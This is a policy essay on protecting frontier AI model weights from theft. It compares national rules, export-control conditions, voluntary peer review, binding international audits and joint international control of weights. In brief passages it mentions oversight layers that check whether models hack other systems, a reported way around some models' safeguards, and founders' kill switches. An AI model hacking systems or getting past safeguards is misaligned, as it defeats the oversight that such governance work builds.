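On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". However, its main provisions on frontier models deal with testing. Officials use a classified process to measure how good a model is at hacking, and the director of the NSA decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

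The order's conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk apply to the access the government receives. The order does not require developers to protect their own weights to any particular level, and its section on frontier models may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers do not take part.

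The help with security comes from a separate document that Trump issued three days later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 4(c) gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies, which can decline all of the help. The government may share threat intelligence, join exercises that attack a company's AI systems, help vet staff and improve the security of data centers. It may also support research that companies cannot do alone and provide technical help like that given to defense contractors. This is close to what Rosen asked for, and it matches the main gaps that the SL5 Task Force found.

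The same memorandum is also meant to get the most advanced models to soldiers and intelligence officers without delay, so the agencies that would help guard the weights are also customers for the models. This need not make them worse guards, since they would want to keep the models from adversaries. But it strengthens RAND's warning about countries whose intelligence services have used state power against domestic companies.

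On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promises four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems;
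- an internal team that checks that these controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

The accord's audits add an outside check, but mainly on how the models behave. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor in the models, and does not mention stolen weights. An auditor might also examine weight security if the company agreed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits without anyone learning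 which had the better defenses.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer or modification, but it lets them choose the level of protection.

### What China and the UK ask of their developers

China has binding rules on computer security, although they were not written for model weights. Under its Multi-Level Protection Scheme, organizations grade their networks from one to five by the damage a breach would do. They register the more important systems with the police, and from level three upward an approved assessor must test them regularly. China's rules for generative AI services deal mainly with training data and the content that models may produce for the public. Officials were also advising leading AI figures not to visit the United States,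 partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information, the Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025.

Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their best models, so those weights can no longer be kept secret. The Chinese state has strong tools for guarding the rest, but a foreign government can't easily tell how it uses those tools.

The UK relies more on advice. In its voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, the government asks developers to track and protect their models along with their other assets. The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to obtain trade secrets for a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, but it doesn't require developers to improve their security. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill to bring large data centers under cybersecurity regulation. Such rules could improve security at the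 data centers where companies store their weights, but they don't create a separate standard for the weights.

National control thus means different things in the three countries. None of these measures requires a frontier developer to show that it could withstand another state's best spies.

### Security terms that travel with chips

A state can set security rules outside its borders if other countries need what it sells. Advanced AI chips depend heavily on American technology, so the US Commerce Department can require export licenses for them and attach conditions. A buyer that breaks the conditions may lose its next shipment. This gives one government an enforcement power that an international agency's members would have to grant it by treaty.

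The most ambitious attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, in its last week in office. It introduced an export control on the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Exporters needed a license to send these weights abroad unless they were headquartered in the United States or one of 18 close allies and met the rule's security conditions. The rule also let data center operators apply for standing approval to import advanced chips. Applicants had to meet requirements including FedRAMP High, the strictest general security baseline for cloud services that handle unclassified US government data.

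The rule could thus have required a foreign company to meet an American security standard in its own country. It placed no equivalent requirement on an American developer that kept its weights in the United States, because an export control applies only when something leaves the country.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The main security conditions were therefore never tested in practice.

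Washington has since negotiated such terms deal by deal. When the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the Emirates promised strong protections against the diversion of American technology, and the Commerce Department said that American companies would operate the data centers. In November 2025 the department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. It made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not specify them in its announcement.

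Supporters of national control see such deals as a substitute for an international agency. The deals are quicker to negotiate, carry a penalty, and involve only countries that want the chips. But they are only as strong as the seller's willingness to put enforcement ahead of the sale. They can't constrain a Chinese developer that runs its models on Chinese chips, and a buyer's neighbors have no way of knowing what it promised.

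### People who have no vote in the matter

The main objection to national control is that people in other countries depend on decisions they cannot see or influence. A model stolen in California could help someone attack a hospital in Kenya, but Kenyans have no say in how well an American company guards it. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Program official, argues that arrangements between the leading labs and their host governments are becoming permanent before the UN has any presence where frontier models are made.

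In June 2026, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after somebody reported a way around their safeguards. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone for 18 days. The Commerce Department then allowed Anthropic to release its most capable model to about a hundred American institutions. European officials complained publicly about depending on decisions made in Washington.

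The directive concerned access to the models, not theft of their weights. Nobody had reported the weights stolen, and switching off a service does not make its weights any safer. The episode does show how quickly a single government can make a decision for users everywhere, and how little those users can do about it.

A supporter of national control can reply that access is a misleading comparison, because a government may gain from denying foreigners the use of a model but gains nothing from letting thieves have the weights. The developer's home country stands to lose both its safety and its technical lead, so it has more reason than anyone else to prevent the theft, and people abroad benefit from its efforts without paying for them. Giving those people a vote would make the arrangement fairer, but it would not make the weights harder to steal.

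This reply is convincing about whether a government will want to protect the weights, but less convincing about how much protection it will choose. Rosen told the Financial Times that isolating systems and restricting employees' access could slow AI development. A government racing to develop AI may accept more risk of theft to avoid that delay. It will consider the harm a stolen model could do at home, but has much less reason to consider the harm in other countries, such as Kenya.

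## The case for shared standards and voluntary peer review

A government that refuses to take orders from outsiders may still want their advice on how well its AI companies guard their weights. Supporters of shared standards and voluntary review want an international body to write or endorse a common security standard, and to send experts to review a developer when its government asks. The government would then decide what to do with the findings. Kenyans would still have no vote on how an American company protects its models, but they could read the standard the company claims to meet.

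### What rivals could write down together

Having rivals on the board is less risky for a body that only writes standards, and Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) explain why in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. They compared four kinds of work on which countries such as the United States and China might cooperate: methods for verifying claims about AI systems, written protocols and best practices, shared infrastructure, and ways of evaluating models. For each kind, they considered four risks: cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets about other technology, such as a country's digital infrastructure, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

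Bucknall and colleagues judged that rivals could more easily cooperate on verification research and written protocols than on shared infrastructure or joint evaluations. They based these judgments on argument and historical examples, and left the benefits of cooperation for later work.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could jointly develop protocols for encrypting very large weight files, and methods for a third party to confirm that a developer's security is adequate without accessing the weights. They also suggest common specifications for connecting AI systems to hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that hold encryption keys. Developers would keep their weights, specific security measures and other secrets confidential. Countries would share only high-level protocols, and would have to avoid revealing weaknesses in systems already in use.

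One precedent is cryptography, where countries worked on common requirements through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) but kept control of their own implementations. In another, from the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

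Both precedents fit the lower security levels best. Bucknall and colleagues consider protocols low-risk because writing them mostly means codifying what all parties already know. Two-person approval, for example, is familiar to every competent security team. At SL5, some of the necessary hardware doesn't exist yet, so writing a standard would mean inventing defenses together, and an intelligence service that helped design them would have a head start on breaking them. Good encryption stays secure even when an attacker knows how it works, because the attacker still lacks the key, but a vetting procedure has no key to protect it.

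States and companies also use standard-setting to get ahead of each other. World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones, to prevent favoritism. Bucknall and colleagues say Chinese actors have used this requirement to justify imposing telecommunications standards on foreign companies in China, after largely pushing those standards through the international body themselves. They consider such misuse the exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

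### Who could write the standard

Several bodies already publish standards for AI security in general, but they have written very little about weights.

In October 2026, ISO and the IEC, its sister organization for electrical standards, published ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on security threats to AI systems that their experts had begun work on four years earlier. According to IsecT's guide *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including model theft, with about a page of advice on each, but largely disregards insiders. That is a serious gap for weight security, since RAND designed its SL3 security level partly to stop theft by a company's own staff.

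ETSI, a European standards body with members in more than 60 countries, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Only one provision mentions model weights. It requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where weights "could be confidential", but doesn't specify what the protections should be proportionate to. The standard recommends using independent security testers but doesn't require it.

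The UK government published its voluntary code on AI security in February 2025. ETSI issued its first version of the text in April, with the same 13 principles and five phases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* (2025). In December ETSI adopted it as a European standard, which gave national standards bodies until the end of September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. The UK now plans to update its code to match the standard, Wired-Gov reports.

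When critics call international bodies slow, supporters of an international standard can point to those ten months, since endorsing a national text saves years of drafting. But the speed was probably partly due to the content, because hardly anyone has a reason to fight over "proportionate protections", whereas a developer might fight hard over a cap on the data that can leave its servers.

ETSI was more specific in *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), which it wrote for designers of computers that run AI models. A platform must keep models confidential in storage and in transit, process them in isolated environments, and block remote logins with full administrator rights. ETSI also recommends hardware-bound decryption, which lets only a designated machine decrypt a model, so a thief who copies the encrypted file can't read it elsewhere. These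 requirements are the most useful of the group for protecting weights, but they don't cover the people who work around the machine, and ETSI doesn't sort them by the attacker they should stop.

National AI institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as a network of "AI Safety Institutes", then dropped "safety" from the name to concentrate on measurement, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains. The network's July 2026 *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* covers third-party evaluators. A review service for weight security would need similar agreement on how outsiders should work, but checking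 who can copy a model takes different skills from measuring its capabilities.

The American member, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works closer to the subject. In June 2025 the commerce secretary told it to develop guidelines for improving the security of AI systems, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. NIST has since drafted guidance on securing AI data centers, SP 800-239, and invited comments until September 25, 2026, according to the law-firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). An international body could take up a finished version, much as ETSI did with the British code.

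Work on shared standards could also start with definitions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists gaps in existing standards, including the lack of a definition of weights as critical data and of common terms for events such as weight theft. Developers and data center operators therefore either treat their buildings like ordinary data centers or improvise. Agreeing on definitions would require little from governments and reveal no secrets.

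The developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July 2024 it issued *Foundational Security Practices*, which recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, requiring two or more administrators to cooperate on critical tasks, and monitoring staff for unusual behavior. It also suggests independent audits where no rule requires them. The Forum introduced the brief as the first in a series that would go deeper. Two years later, it lists briefs on distillation and on the security of AI agents, but no second brief on protecting weights.

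Whoever writes the standard also has to decide which countries take part. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes three possible groups: the governments that signed a declaration on AI in Seoul in 2024, a group built around the United States and China, and the ISO/IEC committee on AI, whose broad membership includes Brazil, Egypt and India. The network of institutes is small enough to agree quickly, but it leaves out China. ISO and the IEC bring American and Chinese experts into the same committees, but they took four years to produce a page on model theft.

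### What came of Hiroshima and Seoul

Governments have already tried voluntary commitments. In October 2023 the G7 countries issued a code of conduct through their Hiroshima process. It calls on developers to invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders, and gives securing model weights as an example. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to invest in similar measures to protect their unreleased weights. Neither text set a level of protection or created a body to check that developers met it.

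The main result was more documents. At Seoul, companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks describing how they will identify and manage their models' risks. Some had already done so, and Bucknall and colleagues count 13 more that agreed to do so by the next summit. Seventeen Chinese companies signed separate commitments organized by a think tank under China's industry ministry.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) examined the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found that such frameworks increasingly share an outline but often differ in their terms, processes and implementation. A government that wanted to know which of the five companies protected its weights best would first have to reconcile these differences.

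ETSI's principle on protecting assets also cites the Hiroshima code, so non-binding texts do influence later standards. But they have not produced strong security by themselves. More than two years after the Seoul summit, security reviews reportedly still put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3.

### An illustration: ten days at one developer

The following review is invented. Its procedure comes from the IAEA's advisory missions and its yardstick from RAND's SL3 controls.

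A government asks the international body to review the one frontier developer on its territory. The company must also agree, because many governments cannot order an AI developer to admit reviewers the way a nuclear regulator can order a licensed operator. The government approves eight reviewers and rejects a ninth, who used to work for a competitor.

Before the visit, the team reads the national laws on computer security, the company's security plan, its inventory of every place it keeps a copy of the weights, and the access logs for a sample month. The team also gets summaries of the latest penetration test, in which hired hackers attacked the network, and of the latest search for signs of intruders already inside it.

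On site, the reviewers interview the head of security, the administrators who can unlock the weights, the people who vet new staff, and the data center's operator. They talk to researchers without their managers present, since researchers know which rules people ignore in practice. They watch two administrators approve a request for access. Then they ask the company to copy out a dummy file as large as the weights, and time how long it takes for an alarm to go off.

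The team never sees the weights, the encryption keys or the exact settings that trigger an alarm. The company withholds flaws it has found but not yet fixed, and the government withholds its classified assessment of who is trying to break in. With eight people working ten eight-hour days, the team has less than two and a half person-hours for each of the 262 controls, so it tests a sample and relies on the company's records for the rest.

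Suppose they find a forgotten copy of the weights on a test server, and discover that on weekends one administrator can approve his own requests. Each reader gets a different account:

- **The government** receives a confidential report that describes both problems, marks each control as met, partly met or not shown, and warns that no national regulator has the power to check the repairs.
- **The company** receives the technical details, including the server's location, the faulty setting and a suggested fix for each.
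- **The public** receives one page with the dates, the reviewers' nationalities, the standard they used and a statement that they made recommendations.

The company could also share vulnerabilities with information sharing and analysis organizations, as Barrett and colleagues suggest. Companies use these organizations to warn each other about threats, so other developers could look for forgotten copies of their own.

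### Who would ask

Defenders of voluntary review expect it to spread good practice and build trust. The invented visit illustrates how it could spread good practice. The company learns of two faults its own staff had overlooked, and eight reviewers see how another organization's defenses work.

Peer review does much less for trust between rivals. A foreign government that reads the public page learns that a review took place, but not that the company had lost track of a copy of its weights, or whether anyone fixed the weekend setting. The host country could publish more, as a few countries did after nuclear reviews. But those countries disclosed findings about their regulatory systems, and a rival would mostly want to know about the developer.

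Critics object that the states that most need review will not ask for it. A careless government may not know it is careless, or may want to hide it. The nuclear record only partly supports this objection, since poorer states, usually with foreign aid, invited IAEA reviews well before the large nuclear powers did.

Reluctance among the large powers would do more damage in AI than in nuclear security. Nuclear material is spread over dozens of countries, so the IAEA could do useful work without the large powers. Most frontier models come from a few companies in the United States and China. If neither government asks for a review, the service will have hardly any frontier developers to visit, and offers of aid won't persuade either government to ask. A single invitation would show little about a country's overall security, because its government could put forward its best-defended company and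 leave out the others.

Some smaller states have a reason to request a peer review. Developers that run their models in foreign data centers have to keep copies of the weights there, and countries such as the United Arab Emirates need American approval for the chips. A favorable review could help them get that approval if the US Commerce Department accepted an international team's findings as evidence of good security. Reviews would then take place where governments most want American chips, which may not be where weights are easiest to steal.

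## The case for binding international audits

Neither the United States nor China has much reason to ask for a voluntary review of its AI companies, so supporters of binding audits want to make review mandatory. Under their proposals, developers of sufficiently powerful models would have to have their security checked against an international standard. A developer that failed could lose its license, an export market or access to advanced chips.

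Supporters of binding international audits point to the harm that stolen weights can do abroad and to competition between countries. Strict security takes money and time, so a country that requires it puts its own companies at a disadvantage unless other countries do the same. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) warns of a "race to the bottom" among states. If a minimum standard applied to every country, each government could demand more security without helping foreign competitors.

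### What OpenAI asked for in 2023, and what Altman says now

The best-known version of the idea came from a developer, OpenAI. In its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model and the model's "levels of security".

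The founders did not explain that last phrase, which could mean anything from basic precautions to SL5. They suggested that companies start by voluntarily adopting parts of the scheme and that individual countries then make them law. Models well below the threshold would need no licenses or audits.

Altman still argues for an international body, but he now describes it more loosely. At a New Delhi summit in February 2026, he said the world "may need something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In the Financial Times in July, he proposed "a US-led international forum". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the forum would agree on standards, analyze risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules.

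In September, Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council for international mechanisms to evaluate models and verify that safety measures work, according to UNO Entre Ríos' *Altman advirtió ante la ONU que la IA podría superar el control*. A month later, The Information reported that he had described three possible futures to OpenAI's staff: an inspection body modeled on the IAEA, a joint organization of the leading labs, and a single company that shuts out the others. He seemed to favor the inspection body, according to Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*.

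Altman never repeats in these accounts that an international authority should control levels of security. The forum he proposed in July would also put pressure mainly on countries that buy American models, since losing access would hurt them but hardly hurt the companies that make the models. The binding framework that OpenAI called for in its June strategy paper was a national one. Altman clearly still supports international standards and some kind of checking, but there is little evidence that he still wants an international body to decide how well OpenAI must guard its weights.

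### Four designs

Researchers have worked out the idea in more detail than OpenAI did. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which the national AI safety institutes would oversee compulsory audits of models, information security and management. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency that would monitor companies and data centers directly, backed by an agreement on who may buy advanced chips. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, sketches a corps of international inspectors in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*.

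Weight security is a small part of all four proposals, and they differ in how much they settle.

| Design | Who checks the developer | Security standard | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | The national regulator, whose work the international body assesses | The new body would write it with regulators and companies | Penalties at home; a state that does not enforce the rules loses trade |
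| Scholefield and colleagues | Possibly accredited private auditors | None named | Not specified for security audits |
| Belfield | The international agency, eventually on site | Possibly RAND's SL1 to SL5 | The state can no longer import the most advanced chips |
| Brundage | International inspectors at the largest data centers | A bare minimum that states would negotiate | Left open |

### Who would go inside

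Trager and colleagues would keep international staff out of the leading companies because they think an international body that scrutinized the most advanced developers would probably leak technical secrets. In their design, national regulators license developers, large data centers and models, and require measures against the "unauthorized copying of model weights and code". The international body judges whether a country has adopted the agreed rules and can enforce them.

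But other countries still have to trust what the regulator says about the weights' security. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared outside inspectors to those of an elevator company and said that a sign announcing that the owner had inspected the elevator might not have "the same credibility". They use the remark to support an optional service, in which the international body would monitor companies for states that lack a capable regulator or can't keep the data safe. Smaller countries would therefore tend to get international inspectors, while the United States and China would inspect their own companies.

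Scholefield and colleagues would let accredited private auditors do the security audits, because such audits are common in other risky industries and seem less likely than model evaluations to require sensitive information. The second reason is doubtful for model weights. An auditor can read a company's policies without learning much that a thief could use, but judging whether the defenses would stop a foreign intelligence service would require the kind of detail that host countries withhold even from the IAEA's advisory teams.

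A private auditing profession for frontier AI is only beginning to form. In January 2026 Brundage announced the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit to promote outside audits of frontier models. It is also working on auditing standards, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

Arms control offers some evidence on whom states accept as inspectors. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* reports an analysis that Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari did at a two-day research event in April 2026, using an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties among more than two, an international institution supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of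 cases, about ten times the rate in bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of parties, because two states can manage mutual inspections but a large group needs a neutral staff, whose findings are also harder to dismiss as political.

They read this as strong precedent for an international inspectorate, but it is only decent precedent, because slightly more than half of the multilateral mechanisms worked some other way. The 99 mechanisms also come from only 33 treaties, so many are not independent. Nearly all the treaties they discuss limit what states may do with weapons, so the figures are little help in deciding who should check a company's defenses against thieves.

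The bilateral figure should worry anyone who hopes for a quick deal between Washington and Beijing. If the two countries signed a treaty alone and followed the usual pattern, American officials would inspect Chinese labs and Chinese officials would inspect American ones. That could be tolerable for counting missiles, but it makes little sense when each country is trying to protect its weights from the other's spies. A neutral inspectorate would avoid this problem, although its staff would still be citizens of some country.

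Brundage's inspectors would visit the largest data centers to check that chips were not disappearing and that nobody was sneaking out model weights on thumb drives. There is a Cold War parallel in Votkinsk, where, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Unlike missiles, however, weights can also leave over the network, and many of the attacks on RAND's list work that way. To cover those routes, inspectors would need to check access logs and limits on outgoing data, which would bring them much closer to the company's secrets than a search at the door.

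Inspectors would also have to be skilled at the work. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, whereas senior machine learning engineers at frontier companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Weight security mainly requires security engineers, so the relevant pay gap may be smaller. A company could still easily hire away inspectors who had just learned how its competitors guard their weights. The chemical weapons agency also loses staff because it limits careers there to seven years, a rule that Andersson Sundén and colleagues advise an AI agency not to copy.

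Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely mainly on remote monitoring of electricity use, chip exports and cloud services. Unusual activity would automatically trigger an inspection, because states have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally. Remote monitoring makes sense for finding a secret training run, which uses a great deal of power. Copying model weights uses almost none, so detecting theft would depend mostly on inspectors at the site.

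### A standard that the leading developers would fail

Of the four proposals, only Belfield's refers to an existing scale for weight security, RAND's security levels. He suggests that governments could agree at international AI summits on the level each model needs, with higher levels for more capable models. The agency would start by comparing companies' promises with independent auditors' findings. For example, it would check whether a company had reached the level of cybersecurity its own policy calls for.

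Binding rules have to set a security level that companies can meet. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met SL3, and OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly still don't exceed it. If an agency demanded SL4 from the start, both companies would fail, and their governments would have to choose between punishing them and suspending the rule. An agency could more realistically begin with SL3, but then the first binding standard wouldn't protect against foreign states, the thieves that worry governments most.

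Brundage accepts that common rules may cover only the most flagrant risks. He still sees value in them, because competitors have less reason to abandon caution when they know everyone is taking basic precautions. For model weights, such rules would mostly help against criminals and dishonest employees.

The proposals also disagree about which companies to cover. Trager and colleagues give 10²⁴ computing operations in training as an example of a threshold, while Belfield uses 10²⁶. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, so only the lower threshold would have required protecting it. Scholefield and colleagues leave the number to the AI safety institutes. Any fixed number will become outdated as better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of computing.

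Updating the security requirements would be harder than adjusting a number. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the procedures the chemical weapons treaty introduced in 1997 largely still work, whereas AI capabilities change within six to 24 months. Trager and colleagues think that a private or public-private organization could revise its rules quickly, and give ISO as one model, but ISO's slow work on model theft gives reason to doubt this.

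Secrecy could slow the revisions further. A government that discovers a new way to steal weights may not want to describe it to an international committee. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without giving the technical reason, much as intelligence services pass findings to the IAEA without revealing their sources. They admit that other members may find the recommendation less persuasive. A rival might also suspect that the new rule was meant to slow it down.

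### What a failure would cost

Trager and colleagues have the most developed proposal for enforcement. A data center operator that broke its security requirements would face domestic penalties and could lose its license. A state whose regulator did not enforce the rules would lose its international certificate. Other members would then refuse to import goods made with that state's AI, and could stop selling it chips.

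They also suggest that each member should have to enforce these trade restrictions to hold its own certificate. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort, and each state would rather leave it to somebody else. Under this arrangement, punishment would happen by default, and it would take effort to prevent it. The weak point is that a large market's departure could persuade others to drop the restrictions.

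Part of the evidence for binding audits comes from the Financial Action Task Force, which puts countries with weak controls on money laundering on public "black" and "grey" lists. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. The threat of exclusion probably gets governments to change their laws, but the figures don't measure the effect on money laundering itself. Similarly, a country with good laws could earn a certificate for weight security while a forgotten copy of the weights remains on a test server.

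Belfield proposes enforcing the agency's standards through a Secure Chips Agreement, under which states that did not meet them could not import the most advanced chips. He models it on the NPT's rule against exporting nuclear material to countries without safeguards. Chips become outdated within a few years or even months, so a country couldn't protect itself by stockpiling them. Sales could resume once the country complied. Only a few suppliers would have to cooperate, mainly in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

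This penalty works best on countries that do not lead in AI. Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency, partly because the United States and its allies fear Chinese espionage, and American export controls already restrict what China can buy. The United States is very unlikely to cut off its own companies. That leaves importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which Belfield thinks might resent the arrangement. They already accept security conditions in their chip deals with Washington, so the agreement would mostly add a published standard and require them to satisfy more than one government.

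Scholefield and colleagues say in their summary that the network of institutes would have authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. In their detailed recommendations, the pause follows from an audit of the *model*. If the institutes judge the model too dangerous, the member states make sure that the developer stops. They do not say what happens to a company that fails a *security* audit. An institute could argue that a capable model with poor security poses an unacceptable risk of misuse, since misuse is among the dangers the audits cover.

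Even so, a pause is an odd remedy for poor security. It stops the company from making new weights but doesn't protect the ones it already has. It would be better to order the company to delete spare copies, restrict access or take the weights off connected networks until it fixed the fault.

Brundage acknowledges that inspection does not settle the question. He wrote while Iran was being bombed, even though, in his view, hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about its nuclear program. Even when an agency establishes the facts, governments can remain just as divided about what to do. Trager and colleagues add that when the IAEA finds a violation, it refers the case to the UN Security Council, where the response depends on politics. The United States and China can each veto action there, so a referral would achieve little against a developer in either country.

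### Weights can be copied, uranium can be counted

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" often begin with the difference between software and nuclear material. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an essay for the think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) point out that nobody can build a nuclear weapon without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave traces that inspectors can measure. AI is software with countless uses, and anyone can download an open-weight model. Afina and Lewis conclude that verification like the IAEA's would not work for AI.

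One objection to verifying what a *state* does, such as whether it is secretly training or using a model that it promised not to, is that models are intangible. Belfield replies that the process of making them is tangible. He expects that by 2030 the largest training runs could need tens of millions of today's chips and five gigawatts of electricity, which would be difficult to hide. Brundage also thinks that computing is easier to monitor than nuclear technology, because single companies dominate key steps in making advanced chips.

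Their reply works until training ends. After that the model is a file, and no inspector can measure how many copies exist. Brundage himself expects an agency could track the ten largest data centers and the ten most capable models but would find the top hundred much harder. A state would need far fewer chips to use stolen weights in secret than were needed to train them.

Auditing how well a company guards its weights does not require counting copies of them, because the auditor tests the company's security measures. Afina and Lewis do not oppose such audits. They recommend "robust auditing requirements" for AI products, modelled on those of the US Food and Drug Administration. They also favour an international agency, but one that gathers evidence and supports negotiations.

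Copying does make security audits less informative. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so a clean audit shows that the company took precautions but not that they worked. An agency could keep certifying a developer for years after someone had stolen its best model.

Belfield disputes some critics' claim that the IAEA is a failure, and Afina and Lewis describe its safeguards work as "extraordinarily successful" apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. But that record comes from safeguards inspections, and governments refused to let the IAEA check physical protection in the same way.

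Supporters of binding audits therefore have to explain why governments would accept them for model weights after rejecting them for plutonium. Trager and colleagues answer that a few willing states could start without a treaty and write the audit requirements into their trade laws, and others would join to gain access to their markets. Each government would keep control of inspections in its own country, which removes one reason to refuse. But it would still have to accept an outside body's verdict on its regulator, and face a penalty if the regulator failed.

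Scholefield and colleagues concede that their treaty may require the public and governments to see the risk differently, and that people may react only to evidence of actual harm. They want companies to report incidents so that such evidence builds up. This plan works poorly for weight theft, because a company can report only the thefts it notices.

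## The case for holding weights under joint international control

Even the strictest audit leaves the weights with the company, in a building its government can enter at any time. Some researchers would go further and have several states, or an agency that answers to them, hold the weights so that no single state could use or release a model alone. They worry at least as much about the country that legitimately has the model as about thieves.

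### Nine founders and a divided model

The most detailed plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), by William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organization Forethought. He proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", an organization of states that would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. He presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

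The nine founding members would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. China could buy a stake and join later. MacAskill doesn't make China a founder because he presumes the United States would refuse.

Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders a combined 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing with the project, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could therefore decide most questions alone, but major decisions, including any release of weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

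If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. Half of the project's data centers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches.

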